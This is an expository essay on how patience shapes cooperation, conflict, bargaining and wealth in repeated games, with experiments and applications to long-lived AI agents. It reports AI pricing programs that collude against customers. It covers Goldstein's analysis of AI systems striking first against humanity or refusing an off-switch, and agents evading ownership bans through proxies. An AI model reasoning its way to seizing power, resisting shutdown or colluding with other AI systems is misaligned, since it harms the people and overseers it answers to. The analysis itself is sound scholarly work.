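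Cooperation requires less patience if other members punish defection too. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that a community can sustain cooperation even when each member knows only their own experience. A player who experiences one defection starts to defect against everyone, and so do that player's later partners, until cooperation collapses throughout the group and the original defector suffers as well. Because the collapse spreads exponentially at first, the patience required rises only with the logarithm of the size of the group, as Wolitzky explains. Going from a thousand members to a million roughly doubles the time the collapse takes.

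A community that relies on this threat is fragile because one mistake or malicious member can set off the collapse. People also do not seem to use the threat much. Dal Bó and Fréchette describe an experiment with groups of 6 and 14 and a continuation probability of 0.9, where the threat could in theory have sustained cooperation. When members met at random and anonymously, cooperation fell to about the level of a game played once. Another experiment found more cooperation in groups of four, though its payoffs favoured cooperation even in a single round. For a large population of artificial agents, a shared record of who did what would probably be a safer basis for cooperation than contagion.

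### A known last round

If both players know which round is last, cooperation unravels from the end, as explained in the first section. This holds however patient the players are, because the argument does not use δ.

People behave partly in this way. Dal Bó, in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, an experiment published in 2005, had 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles play prisoner's dilemmas for money, never meeting the same partner in more than one game. In some sessions a game lasted exactly four rounds. In others, the roll of a four-sided die gave each round a three-in-four chance of leading to another, so that the expected length was also four. The table gives the percentage of players who cooperated once they had some experience:

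| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly four rounds | 34.6 | 21.6 | 19.0 | 10.6 |
| Three-in-four chance of another round | 46.2 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 34.6 |

When players knew a round was the last, they cooperated about as rarely as in single-round games. Contrary to the unravelling argument, they did not defect from the start, but cooperation in the four-round games declined as players gained experience.

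Cooperation unravels only if the players share knowledge of the end date. Salmi (2024), in *Private Information about the Game Horizon*, analysed two partners who each know when they will leave but not when the other will. The game ends when either leaves. A partner with two rounds left has reason to cooperate, because the other probably expects the relationship to continue and will reward cooperation in the next round. If the departure dates are independent, the partners can cooperate until the last round under exactly the same condition as if neither knew any date. If the dates are closely correlated, simple trigger strategies fail. But Salmi proved that more complicated strategies, in which partners begin to defect at random as their own date approaches, can still sustain cooperation for most of a long game unless the correlation is perfect.

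The retirement dates of commercial AI models are often public, which is the worst case for cooperation between the models. Cooperation would suffer less if each operator disclosed its model's date only to that model.

### Institutions with mortal members

Jacques Crémer showed in 1986 that members of an organisation can keep cooperating even when their departure dates are publicly known, if they leave at different times. Suppose two grid companies each appoint managers for ten-year terms, and each company changes its manager halfway through the other manager's term. The managers play a prisoner's dilemma once a year, do not discount future payoffs, and care only about their own terms. By convention, both cooperate every year, except that a manager in the final year of a term may defect while the other still cooperates. Anyone who breaks the convention faces defection until they retire.

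A manager who defects in year nine collects 5 but then gets only 1 in year ten, for a total of 6. Keeping to the convention brings 3 and then 5, a total of 8. In year five, when the other manager is about to retire, a manager who refuses to cooperate gets 1 unit instead of 0 but loses 12 over the rest of the term. A manager who keeps to the convention collects 29 units in ten years, compared with 10 under constant defection. If both managers started and finished on the same dates and nobody replaced them, their cooperation would unravel.

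The arrangement works because younger managers give older ones a privileged final year and expect the same from their own successors. It requires each new manager to learn what happened before they arrived. In another 1992 article, Kandori proved a folk theorem for overlapping generations in general.

Friedman and Resnick found something similar for players who do not know when they will leave. If the players cannot change their names, full cooperation remains possible even when half of them leave after every round. They also cite a model by Steven Tadelis in which players can sell their names when they leave, which gives them a reason to protect the name's reputation until then.

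An undying agent is therefore not uniquely suited to reciprocity. A company that replaces its models every 18 months could be as reliable a partner as one model that runs for centuries, if each new model inherits the last one's record and has reason to protect it. An undying agent does avoid the problems of passing on records and giving each outgoing model a reason to behave.

### How people use the opportunity

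The grim-trigger threshold predicts fairly well when people will cooperate at all. Dal Bó had students play two games with thresholds of 0.54 and 0.45. At a continuation probability of one half, cooperation was an equilibrium only in the second game. Both players cooperated in 3% of rounds in the first game and 19% in the second. Across both games, the cooperation rate was about 9% when play lasted a single round, 27% at a continuation probability of one half and 37% at three quarters. Most players did not cooperate even when cooperation was an equilibrium.

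Dal Bó and Fréchette found the same pattern when they pooled data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. By their seventh game, 14% of players cooperated in the first round when cooperation was not an equilibrium and 49% when it was. Experience made a large difference. For one set of payoffs, their estimates imply that raising the continuation probability from about 0.1 to 0.9 increases first-round cooperation from 49% to 62% among beginners, and from 20% to 81% by the fifteenth game.

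Doubt about the partner explains part of the shortfall. The threshold of 0.5 applies to a player who is sure that the other follows grim trigger. If the player thinks the other is equally likely to follow grim trigger or to defect every time, cooperation is better only when δ is at least 0.6, because a player who cooperates with a defector loses a unit in the first round. In one game the survey describes, very few players cooperated even though the continuation probability was 0.75 and the threshold was 0.5. The loss from cooperating with a defector in that game was eight times the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection.

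Very patient players need much less trust to cooperate. If the other player either follows grim trigger or always defects, then with Axelrod's payoffs and a δ of 0.9, cooperating in the first round is worthwhile when the chance of grim trigger is at least 6%. At a δ of 0.99, a 0.5% chance is enough. This is probably the best theoretical reason to expect patient agents to try cooperation, though it assumes that being wrong does no more harm than one bad round. Dal Bó and Fréchette found high rates of cooperation only in games that strongly favoured it by this kind of measure.

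Doubt about what the other player will do is not the only obstacle to cooperation. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) removed that doubt by having people play against a computer and telling them it followed grim trigger. The participants, 100 students and 149 online workers, each played 24 games with continuation probabilities from 0.1 to 0.7. The payoffs again put the threshold at 0.5, so the best plan was to cooperate throughout when the probability was above 0.5 and defect throughout when it was below.

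Only 2% of the students and 1% of the online workers did this without an error. People did respond to the chance of further rounds, as first-round cooperation among the students rose from 10% at a continuation probability of 0.1 to 76% at 0.7. But over half of each group cooperated at 0.4, where defection paid more. Over half also cooperated at least once after defecting, when cooperation could no longer benefit them. Many cooperated for a while and then defected in what they guessed would be the last round, although the chance of another round never changed. In a further group, who played games with higher continuation probabilities, 3% made no errors.

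An artificial agent that can do the arithmetic should avoid some of these errors, so human results may understate how well it would use a long horizon. The experiments also differ greatly from the situation of an agent with an indefinite lifespan. A continuation probability creates a risk that a game will end within minutes, usually with a few cents at stake in each round, and no participant had to give up a large gain for benefits centuries later.

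### Cooperation at other people's expense

Cooperation in a repeated game benefits the players but can harm other people. Two competing shops, for example, face a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means keeping prices high and defecting means undercutting the other. If the shops are patient, they can keep prices high by threatening a price war, and their customers pay more. The two agents on the power grid could likewise honour their sharing agreement for centuries while overcharging every household they serve.

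Simple learning programs can find such arrangements without being told to. Emilio Calvano and colleagues reported in 2020 that pricing programs in a simulated market learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. The programs used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-run value of each action by trial and error. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other responded by cutting its own, and both then gradually returned to high prices. The programs colluded less when the researchers lowered the discount factor, as the theory of repeated games predicts. Sara Fish and colleagues later found prices above the competitive level among pricing agents that use large language models.

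High prices can also arise without any threat of punishment, as Eshwar Ram Arunachaleswaran and colleagues showed in a 2025 paper, so they do not prove that sellers have a long time horizon. In the paper's model, one seller commits to a common type of learning algorithm that adjusts to past results, and a rival then chooses the prices that earn it the most against that algorithm. Prices end up close to monopoly levels. A ban on retaliatory pricing would therefore not necessarily protect customers.

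## Why patience can favour attack when victory is permanent

The folk theorem assumes that the victim of a betrayal will still be there to retaliate. If an attacker can eliminate the victim, the threat of retaliation disappears, and patience may make a fight more attractive. Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996, *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*) found this effect of patience in a two-period model of conflict. Agents wasted more of their resources when they valued the future more. The waste also rose with the agents' initial wealth, how fast their resources could grow and the effectiveness of conflict.

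In Skaperdas and Syropoulos's model, the agents had no way to settle. Michelle Garfinkel and Skaperdas showed in 2000 that a longer shadow of the future can also lead rivals to choose war over a settlement, even when neither misjudges the other.

### Arming for ever or fighting once

*Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) models two rivals who compete for a prize worth Y in each round, with no fixed last round. No court can enforce a promise to disarm, so they must spend e_A and e_B on arms in every round, whether or not they fight. If they settle, they divide the prize. If they fight, they destroy D of that round's prize, and the loser drops out for good. The winner then takes the whole prize in every later round and no longer needs arms.

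Since the rivals can divide the prize however they like, it is enough to compare what the two would get between them. They have already paid for the current round's arms. From then on, settling in every round is worth

Y + (Y − e_A − e_B) × δ/(1−δ),

and fighting now is worth

Y − D + Y × δ/(1−δ).

Fighting is worth more if (e_A + e_B) × δ/(1−δ) is greater than D, which means

δ > D / (e_A + e_B + D).

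With a prize of 100, arming costs of 30 for each side and destruction of 30, the critical discount factor is 30/90, or 1/3. If the discount factor is higher than that, no division of the prize can make both sides prefer peace.

The multiple δ/(1−δ), or 1/ρ, sets how much destruction two patient rivals would accept to stop paying for arms, just as it earlier set the largest temptation a patient agent would turn down. If rounds are a year apart, rivals with a 5% discount rate would fight even if war destroyed almost 1,200 units, which is 20 years of arming costs or 12 years of the prize. At a discount rate of 0.1%, they would fight even if it destroyed almost 60,000.

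The two sides in this model can be identical, neither is deceived or growing weaker, and before the fight each expects to gain from it. They would do better still if both disarmed, saving the cost of the arms and avoiding the destruction. But a threat of later punishment cannot keep them disarmed, because a side that secretly armed could eliminate the other and face no punishment.

Patience also makes the armed peace more expensive. When McBride and Skaperdas let the rivals choose how much to spend on arms, more patient rivals spent more, because winning was worth more to them. In one example, raising δ from 0.9 to 0.95 more than doubled their spending. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, describes the same trade-off for states, which may prefer to fight if deterring an attack for ever costs more than trying to eliminate the threat.

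### Would people fight?

McBride and Skaperdas tested the prediction on 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, using the same prize and costs. In each match, two students separately chose to "split" or "flip". If both chose to split, each received 20 points a round, which is half the prize minus the cost of arms. If either chose to flip, the computer picked a winner at random. The winner received 40 points in the first round and 100 in every later one. The loser lost 30 points in the first round and received nothing after that.

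| Continuation probability | Expected points each, if both split | Expected points each, if either flips | Choices to flip | Matches in which both split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

A longer future made people less cooperative in this game, whereas it made them more cooperative in Dal Bó's prisoner's dilemma experiment, which used the same three continuation probabilities. Settlements were much rarer than choices to settle, because either player could start a fight alone.

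The rise in flipping between continuation probabilities of 0 and 0.5 is well supported, but the further rise at 0.75 is not. Students who met the probabilities in increasing order flipped 51% of the time at 0.5 and 73% at 0.75, while those who met them in decreasing order flipped about equally often at both. Understanding seems to have mattered. Of the 52 students who said afterwards that a higher continuation probability had made them more likely to flip and could explain why, two thirds had flipped more often at both 0.5 and 0.75 than at 0, compared with 4 of the other 20.

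The students made one choice per match and could not disarm, offer a different split or punish anyone. The results therefore show that people respond to the value of a lasting victory when the rules guarantee one, but they provide little evidence about whether people would avoid the fight if the rules allowed it.

### Attacking before a rival grows stronger

Patience can also lead to war when one side expects to become weaker, as in the commitment problem from the first section. In Fearon's model of preventive war, two sides divide a resource worth 1 in every round. The rising side proposes a division, and the declining side either accepts it or fights. A war reduces each side's payoff by c once and gives the winner the whole resource permanently. The rising side would win a war with probability p₁ in the first round and a higher probability p₂ in any later round.

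If the declining side fights at once, it can expect

(1−p₁)/(1−δ) − c.

If it waits, the rising side will later offer it only as much as it could get by fighting then, which is (1−p₂)/(1−δ) − c. The most the rising side can add is the whole of the first round's resource. Peace is therefore worth at most

1 + δ × [(1−p₂)/(1−δ) − c].

Multiplying both expressions by 1−δ and rearranging shows that the declining side attacks if

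δp₂ − p₁ > c(1−δ)².

As δ rises, the left side grows and the right side shrinks, so a more patient declining side is more likely to attack.

Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011) tested this model with p₁ = 0.3, p₂ = 0.7 and c = 0.2. When δ is 0.3, the left-hand side is −0.09 and the right-hand side is 0.098, so the model predicts peace. When δ is 0.7, they are 0.19 and 0.018, so it predicts war. The prediction switches at exactly δ = 0.5. At the higher δ, the declining side expects 2.13 from fighting and at most 1.56 from peace, so it would fight even if the rising side offered it everything in the first round.

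Tingley set δ through the continuation probability, and thirty-six students played for money at each value. Each student played every other student in the session once, then again. The table shows how often they rejected first-round offers in the second set of games, when they had some experience. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large in the predicted direction if δ had no effect.

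| First-round offer | Rejected at δ = 0.3 | Rejected at δ = 0.7 | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 51% | 63% | 0.08 |
| Half or more | 45% | 61% | below 0.05 |
| 0.7 or more | 35% | 61% | below 0.01 |

The overall comparison is weak evidence, since the difference is not significant at the usual 0.05 level and did not appear the first time through, when the rates were 55% and 54%. Low offers probably obscured the difference. At a δ of 0.3, the declining side should accept 0.73 or more, but the average offer was only 0.63, so many rejections made sense even for impatient players. The effect is much clearer for generous offers, though even there behaviour was far from the model's prediction that patient players would reject every offer.

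The δ in Fearon's condition measures the declining side's patience. The rising side wants peace, and the more patient it is, the more it is willing to concede to keep it. At a δ of 0.7, it would expect 1.77 from giving up the whole first round and keeping the peace, but only 0.8 from an immediate war. A patient agent that expects to grow stronger therefore has good reason to be generous at first.

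### When patience changes sides

These models discount the future in the same way as the folk theorem, so their opposite results must come from the payoffs. The results depend on whether the victim of a defection can still punish the defector, and on whether the defector gains once or keeps gaining over time.

Suppose one of the agents on the power grid earns 3 units a year by cooperating. It could cheat and earn 5 for one year, but its partner would then defect for ever, leaving it with 1 a year. Or it could spend 60 units on seizing the other half of the grid and earn 5 a year for ever, with no partner left to punish it. The table shows the present value of each plan, with the best in bold.

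| Discount rate | Cooperate | Cheat and be punished | Seize the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150% | 5.0 | **5.7** | −51.7 |
| 5% | **63** | 25 | 45 |
| 1% | 303 | 105 | **445** |
| 0.1% | 3,003 | 1,005 | **4,945** |

A very impatient agent cheats, a moderately patient one cooperates and a very patient one attacks. The agent switches from cooperation to attack when its discount rate falls below about 3.4%.

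Patience reduces the importance of anything that happens only once. The cheat gains the extra 2 units once, and the attacker bears the cost of 60 once. A very patient agent mainly compares steady incomes, which are 3 a year for cooperating, 1 for cheating and 5 for seizing the grid. Patience would favour cooperation if the defeated operator could keep sabotaging power lines and hold the winner's income below 3. It would also favour cooperation if destroying the partner brought only a single payment and left the agent with less than 3 a year, even if nobody could punish the agent.

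Patience does not make up for poor odds, however. Suppose the partner would defect for ever if the attack failed. At a discount rate of 1%, the attack is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 65%. At 0.1%, this threshold drops to 51%, and it never falls below 50%, however patient the agent is. A risk-averse agent would want better odds.

Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens (2023) produced both results in a single model in *Why Does the Folk Theorem Do Not Seem to Work*. Two countries share a resource in every round. If neither has weapons, each gets half. A country that arms slightly while the other is unarmed takes everything for one round, but from then on both arm heavily and get a quarter each. Disarmed peace can last if δ is at least 2/3, in line with the folk theorem.

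The researchers then added a random opportunity for the winner of a war to eliminate the loser permanently, at a further cost. Suppose war destroys 30% of one round's resource and elimination costs ten rounds' worth. By their formula, disarmed peace is possible only if δ is between about 0.67 and 0.90. Countries more patient than this can hold down their spending on arms for a while, but they go to war as soon as the opportunity arrives. If elimination costs less than 2.7 rounds' worth, no level of patience supports disarmed peace.

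The damage from war can also last. Powell points out that a one-off loss becomes negligible as δ approaches 1, but a permanent loss does not. In his version of the preventive-war model, the declining side makes the offers and war permanently destroys a share d of the resource. If the rising side's chance of victory is about to increase by Δ, very patient sides fight when Δ(1−d) > d. For an increase from 0.3 to 0.7, as in Tingley's experiment, war would not be worth fighting if it permanently destroyed more than about 29% of the resource, however patient the two sides were.

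### War between AI and humanity

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applied these models to future AI systems. His argument covers systems that have goals in conflict with human ones, can anticipate other agents' decisions and are about as powerful as humanity. It excludes vastly stronger systems, because a side that could win with almost no losses would have little reason to bargain.

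Goldstein's main concern is a shift in power. Developers can expect AI systems to improve with more data and computing power. Some abilities may appear suddenly, and AI systems may speed up progress by improving themselves. People therefore could not trust an AI system to keep today's bargain once it was stronger. That would give people a reason to attack early, and an AI system that foresaw this would have a reason to attack first.

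In Powell's analysis, if war would permanently destroy a fifth of what is at stake, two evenly matched and very patient sides cannot keep any agreement once attacking first raises a side's chance of victory above 62.5%. A surprise cyberattack might give the side that strikes first an advantage, though nobody knows how large it would be.

Some agreements would themselves shift power. An AI system that accepted an off-switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, as would people if they let the system improve itself. Goldstein doubts that the two sides could easily compromise on either issue. The danger could be greater still because both sides would find it hard to estimate the AI system's strength and would lack familiar limits on war, such as sparing each other's civilians.

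In Fearon's model, humanity would be the declining side, so its patience would matter most, and the argument does not depend on AI systems being unusually patient. A government that looks no further than the next election would have little reason to start a preventive war. A patient AI system would have a reason to make concessions and wait, unless it feared an attack or could already win permanently.

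Goldstein must also assume that AI systems could act as one side. They might pool funds and vote online, or fight as scattered insurgents without a government. But systems that work for competing companies and countries may have more to gain from their human partners than from one another. Conflict between states may be a more immediate danger. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the same commitment problem creates a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence.

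### How gradual is gradual enough?

Rivals can sometimes avoid war during a shift in power by bargaining. Fearon showed in 1996 that they need not fight over something that affects their future strength, such as territory, if each small concession changes the balance only slightly. One side asks for a little more in each round, and the other always does at least as well by conceding as by fighting. Goldstein accepts this, and therefore considers sudden jumps in ability especially dangerous. Powell adds that only a large jump is sure to cause a war that does lasting damage. If war would permanently destroy a fifth of the resource, a single concession would have to change the chance of victory by at least 25 percentage points to make war certain.

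People might therefore avoid a war with an AI system by giving up control in many small steps rather than all at once, but they could still end up with very little of it.

When power shifts by itself, whether the declining side gains by attacking depends on patience. Suppose the rising side's chance of victory climbs steadily from 30% to 70% over 30 years, and a war at any time would permanently destroy a tenth of the resource. If the whole future value of the resource is 100, the declining side can expect 63 from attacking now, a 70% chance of 90.

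A 30-year shift in power can be too fast for patient rivals to handle peacefully, even when impatient rivals could do so. If both sides discount at 1% a year, the rising side can secure 47 by waiting 30 years and then attacking. The two sides' claims then add up to 110, more than the 100 at stake, so no agreement can satisfy both. If they discount at 5%, waiting is worth only 15, and the rising side's best alternative to a deal is to fight now for 27. The claims then add up to 90, which leaves 10 to bargain over.

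### Victories that do not last

Victory is rarely as complete as these models assume. Caro-Burnett and colleagues observe that defeated countries have sometimes recovered and challenged the outcome. When they allowed for this in their model, war brought peace only until the defeated country recovered, and then arming and fighting began again.

On the power grid, suppose the defeated operator has a 5% chance each year of recovering, after which the two sides go back to cooperating. This chance acts as a hazard rate on the victory, so the seizure brings an extra 2 units a year for 20 years on average, or 40 in total. That is less than the 60 units the attacker loses by carrying it out, so no amount of patience would make the attack worthwhile.

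A software agent may be especially hard to eliminate, since one surviving copy could restore it. But a copy with no hardware to run on cannot punish anyone, so an attacker might need to seize only the hardware. Others could still punish the attacker after the victim was gone, for example if a third operator cut off trade with any agent that seized a neighbour's grid. Needing several battles to remove a rival does not guarantee peace, however, as McBride and Skaperdas report that their main result also holds in that case.

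### Promises that bind

Many of these wars happen because nobody can enforce a promise. McBride and Skaperdas expect more patient rivals to have a stronger incentive to build courts and other institutions that could enforce disarmament. In their numerical example, disarming would save the two sides 60 units in every later round.

Enforcement also has to cost less than the war it replaces, and patience makes that harder if the cost recurs every year. Suppose inspectors could guarantee disarmament for a yearly fee, paid for ever, while war would cause a single loss of 30 units. At a discount rate of 5%, the rivals would prefer the inspectors if the fee was below 1.5 units a year. At 1%, the fee would have to be below 0.3 units. Very patient rivals would therefore need enforcement that was cheap to run, unless war would do lasting damage.

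Software agents might have easier options than states do, such as letting a rival inspect their code, if the rival could be sure it was seeing the code actually running. Tingley mentions work by Thomas Chadefaux showing that rivals can remove the commitment problem by bargaining over the distribution of power itself. Goldstein suggests limiting how fast AI systems gain capabilities, and giving them trade and legal rights that would make peace more valuable to them. A limit on growth would directly reduce the shift in power in Fearon's model, if the faster-growing side could not evade it.

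## How patient agents gain wealth and bargaining power

A patient agent can also gain an advantage by turning down a poor offer to wait for a better one, and by reinvesting income that others would spend. Neither involves attacking anyone or breaking an agreement, so the threat of punishment that sustains cooperation does not prevent either.

### The advantage of being able to wait

Suppose the two agents on the power grid could build a new line worth 100 units, but must first agree how to share that value. One proposes a division, and the other either accepts it or waits a round and makes its own proposal. They keep taking turns, with no deadline, until one accepts. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, found the only division that rational agents would reach if each knew the other's discount factor.

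Let x be the share that agent 1 gets when it makes the offer, and y the share that agent 2 gets when it makes the offer. Agent 2 will accept anything worth at least as much to it as waiting a round and getting y, so agent 1 offers it δ₂y and keeps the rest:

x = 1 − δ₂y, and by the same reasoning y = 1 − δ₁x.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

x = (1−δ₂)/(1−δ₁δ₂).

If δ₁ is 0.99 and δ₂ is 0.95, agent 1 gets about 84 of the 100 units. It would still get 83 if agent 2 made the first offer. A round of delay reduces the value of agent 2's expected share by about 5% and agent 1's by only 1%, so agent 2 will accept much less to avoid the delay, and they agree at once.

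When rounds are very short, the two agents' shares are inversely proportional to their discount rates. An agent that discounts at 0.1% a year would get 91% against one that discounts at 1%, and 9% against one that discounts at 0.01%. More patience always raises an agent's share, but it gets more than half only if it is more patient than the other side.

Running costs can matter as much as patience. In another version of Rubinstein's model, each side loses a fixed amount for every round of delay. If two agents are dividing 100 units, and one loses 1 unit a round while the other loses 2, the first would get at least 99.

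An agent that faces a high risk of ending is in a weak bargaining position. Suppose a model has a constant risk of ending, with an average life of 18 months, and cares only about its own payoffs. It bargains with a company that discounts at 5% a year and could continue the talks with the model's replacement. If the bargaining rounds are short, the model would get about 7% of the surplus.

A risk of losing the deal makes the agents' shares more equal. If each refusal carried a 10% risk of losing the chance to build the line, agent 1's share would fall from 84% to 61%, or to 54% if agent 2 made the first offer. Both agents would then have a strong reason to settle quickly.

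People do not bargain exactly as Rubinstein's model predicts. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* gave players unequal discount factors and found that learning, rationality and fairness all affected the outcome. The best-fitting model included a bias toward refusing unequal offers. A patient agent might therefore get less from people than the formula predicts, especially if it asked for 84% of the total.

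### Holding out for better terms

Rubinstein's agents agree immediately, but real negotiations can last for years. To study why, Fearon (1998) combined bargaining with the repeated prisoner's dilemma in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*. In the model, two states first hold out over which of two agreements to adopt, each hoping the other will give way. They then have to keep the chosen agreement under the threat of permanent defection, as in grim trigger.

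Suppose the power line would bring in 100 units a year forever, and the agents can split this income only 60–40 or 40–60. Each agent loses 10 units a year until they agree. After they agree, either could cheat and collect 120 units a year until its partner noticed.

An agent that gives way at once gets 40 units a year. If it holds out instead, every year of delay costs it those 40 units and the 10 it loses without a deal. Winning would bring it an extra 20 units a year, worth 20/r today, where r is the discount rate. Holding out is exactly as good as giving way if the other agent's chance of conceding, per year, is

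50 ÷ (20/r) = 2.5r.

In an equilibrium with delay, both agents concede at this rate, so they take 1/(5r) years on average to agree. Under Fearon's condition for keeping the agreement, the agent with the worse deal will not cheat if r multiplied by the time its partner would take to notice is at most ln(130/80), or about 0.49.

| Discount rate | Longest detection time that still deters cheating | Average delay before agreement |
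|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years | 2 years |
| 5% | 10 years | 4 years |
| 1% | 49 years | 20 years |
| 0.1% | 485 years | 200 years |

A longer shadow of the future makes an agreement easier to enforce. It also makes the agreement harder to reach, because better terms are worth more and the parties lose less by waiting for them.

The agents lose the same proportion of the line's value at every discount rate, because patient agents wait longer but lose less from each year of delay. Each can expect no more than it would have had by conceding at once, so together they lose a fifth of the value. The households that need the electricity would bear more of the harm, since they might go without it for two centuries.

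Even this model has equilibria in which one side concedes at once rather than after a long delay. Fearon notes that if the sides can divide the benefits in any proportion and know each other's position, they typically agree immediately, whatever the discount rate. Software agents could probably exchange many finely graded offers, but they might not know each other's costs.

When neither side knows how much the other loses by waiting, a side that loses little can prove it only by waiting. Fearon worked out a case of this kind with two all-or-nothing deals. The average delay was about 1.08/r years, where r is the annual discount rate, or about 22 years at 5% and 108 years at 1%. The side that lost less by waiting held out longer and won. When the sides can also offer compromises, bargaining theory gives no single answer, since some equilibria have long delays and others do not.

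Fearon's historical evidence fits the model but does not test it directly. In studies of trade, arms and economic negotiations, governments often argue about terms and worry little about cheating. But governments have no reason to negotiate seriously over agreements they expect to fail, so the negotiations historians can study tend to be ones where enforcement looked possible. These cases do not show whether more patient governments take longer to agree.

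The model also suggests that the sides may agree sooner if the benefits last only for a limited time, because they have less reason to spend that time holding out. Two patient agents might quickly settle a ten-year contract when they could not settle a permanent one, although they would have to bargain again when it expired.

### The most patient saver

Patience also affects who accumulates wealth. In 1928 the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey conjectured that if people discounted the future at different rates, society would divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". The economist Robert Becker proved a version of this in 1980. In his model, where households cannot borrow against future wages, the most patient household ends up with all the capital and the others live on their wages.

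Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result to markets where traders face risk and disagree about the future. They studied complete markets, in which people can insure against every possible event and borrow against all their future income. In these markets, discount factors and the accuracy of beliefs, but not attitudes to risk, determine which traders survive, meaning that their consumption does not shrink toward zero.

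The mechanism is easiest to see with logarithmic utility, under which each doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, show that a trader with this utility spends a fraction 1−δ of its wealth in each period and invests the rest. A trader with a yearly δ of 0.99 therefore spends 1% of its wealth each year, while one with a δ of 0.96 spends 4%. If both earn the same return, the ratio of their wealth grows by a factor of 0.99/0.96 every year, and after a century it has grown by

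(0.99/0.96)^100 ≈ 22.

| Years | Growth in relative wealth | Patient trader's share, starting from 50% | Patient trader's share, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.7-fold | 82% | 4.5% |
| 100 | 22-fold | 96% | 18% |
| 200 | 471-fold | 99.8% | 83% |
| 300 | 10,200-fold | 99.99% | 99% |

If the two traders start with equal wealth, the patient one spends a quarter as much as the other in the first year, and its yearly spending does not catch up for 45 years. A human who began saving at 30 would be 75 by then, but an agent that did not age could have centuries left.

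The less patient trader may not become poor in absolute terms. If both traders earned 5% a year, the patient trader's wealth would grow 48-fold in a century and the less patient trader's would slightly more than double. Blume and Easley show that the less patient trader's consumption shrinks toward zero, but they assume that the economy's total resources stay within a fixed limit.

### When the patient saver loses

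The result requires the patient trader to have accurate enough beliefs. Blume and Easley give each trader a survival index,

ln δ − Σ p ln(p/q),

where p is the true probability of each event, q is the probability that the trader gives it, and the sum covers all possible events. Any trader whose index is below the highest one in the market eventually vanishes. Suppose good and bad harvests are equally likely, and a trader with a δ of 0.96 knows this. A trader with a δ of 0.99 loses its whole advantage if it believes that the chance of a good harvest is 62%. If it believes that the chance is 65%, it will bet too heavily on good harvests and eventually lose nearly everything to the less patient trader.

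Incomplete markets can reverse the result even when everyone's beliefs are correct. *Consumption Dynamics in General Equilibrium* (Beker and Chattopadhyay, 2009) gives an example of an economy with only one asset. One agent receives a varying income every period, while the other has only its initial wealth. The second agent's consumption falls to zero in the long run with probability one, even if it is slightly more patient than the first. An artificial agent that lived off an initial endowment could be in a similar position.

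Beker and Chattopadhyay also found that a steady income can protect an impatient agent. If incomes follow a fixed random pattern and an agent's income never falls below some positive level, its consumption cannot shrink to zero in most such economies. In complete markets, the same agent could sell all its future income and end up with nothing. People who trade with very patient agents might therefore be safer if they had some income they could not sign away.

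Property must also be secure. Suppose a government has a 3% chance each year of confiscating everything the patient trader owns. The trader then has only a 5% chance of keeping its property for a century, which cancels the 22-fold gain on average. A trader that foresaw this risk would also have less reason to save. A large fortune may raise the risk, because other people can vote to tax it or just take it.

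### Franklin's two funds

Benjamin Franklin tried something similar with real money. In a 1789 addition to his will, he left £1,000 to Boston and £1,000 to Philadelphia, each worth about $4,400 at the time. The cities would lend the money at 5% interest to young married tradesmen, who would repay it over ten years. Franklin calculated that each fund would reach £131,000 after a century. Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the rest for another century. He expected each fund to have £4,061,000 by the end, or about $18 million at the exchange rate of the 1790s.

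When the 200 years ended in 1990, Boston's fund held roughly $5 million and Philadelphia's roughly $2 million. Both had grown enormously, though inflation had greatly reduced the dollar's value, and neither came close to Franklin's forecast. Some borrowers had failed to repay, and demand for the loans fell as apprenticeships declined. Over 200 years, even a gap of less than half a percentage point in yearly growth would be enough to explain why Boston's fund ended up two and a half times as large as Philadelphia's.

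Franklin was 83 when he made this plan, so people can save patiently without expecting to live much longer. But he needed the cities' managers to carry out his wishes, and after his death he could not replace them or change the terms when tradesmen stopped wanting the loans. An artificial agent that was still running could do both, if the law or the people holding its money allowed it. It could then earn a better return than a fund that had to follow instructions from 1789.

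### Laws against undying owners

Legislators have dealt before with owners that do not die. In medieval England, a lord collected a payment when a tenant died and an heir took over the land. He also controlled the land while the heir was a child and took it back if there was no heir. A monastery never died, so once it owned land, the lord lost this income for good. Lawyers called such ownership mortmain, or "dead hand". Statutes of 1279 and 1290 restricted transfers of land to religious bodies, although the Crown sold exemptions.

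Landowners found a way around the statutes by giving land to individuals, who held it for a monastery's benefit. Parliament did not close this gap until 1391, when it also extended the restrictions to guilds and towns. An artificial agent might use the same method. The law does not generally let software own property, but an agent could direct a company or a human who owned property on its behalf. It could also control cryptocurrency directly if it held the key. A ban on ownership by artificial agents would therefore achieve little unless it also covered assets that others held for them.

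The rule against perpetuities, which English judges developed from 1682, limits how long the dead can control property. In its traditional form, a future claim to property is valid only if it is certain to take effect or fail within 21 years of the death of someone alive when the claim was created. Charities are largely exempt. Many places have relaxed the rule. England now allows 125 years for most new trusts, and South Dakota abolished the rule in 1983, so a private trust there can last for ever.

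Parliament has also restricted compounding itself. Peter Thellusson, a merchant who died in 1797, left most of a fortune of over £600,000 to accumulate until all the sons, grandsons and great-grandsons alive at his death had died. Fearing that such fortunes would grow too large, Parliament passed a law in 1800 that generally limited accumulation to about 21 years. The law came too late to apply to Thellusson's will, but legal costs and poor management consumed most of the growth.

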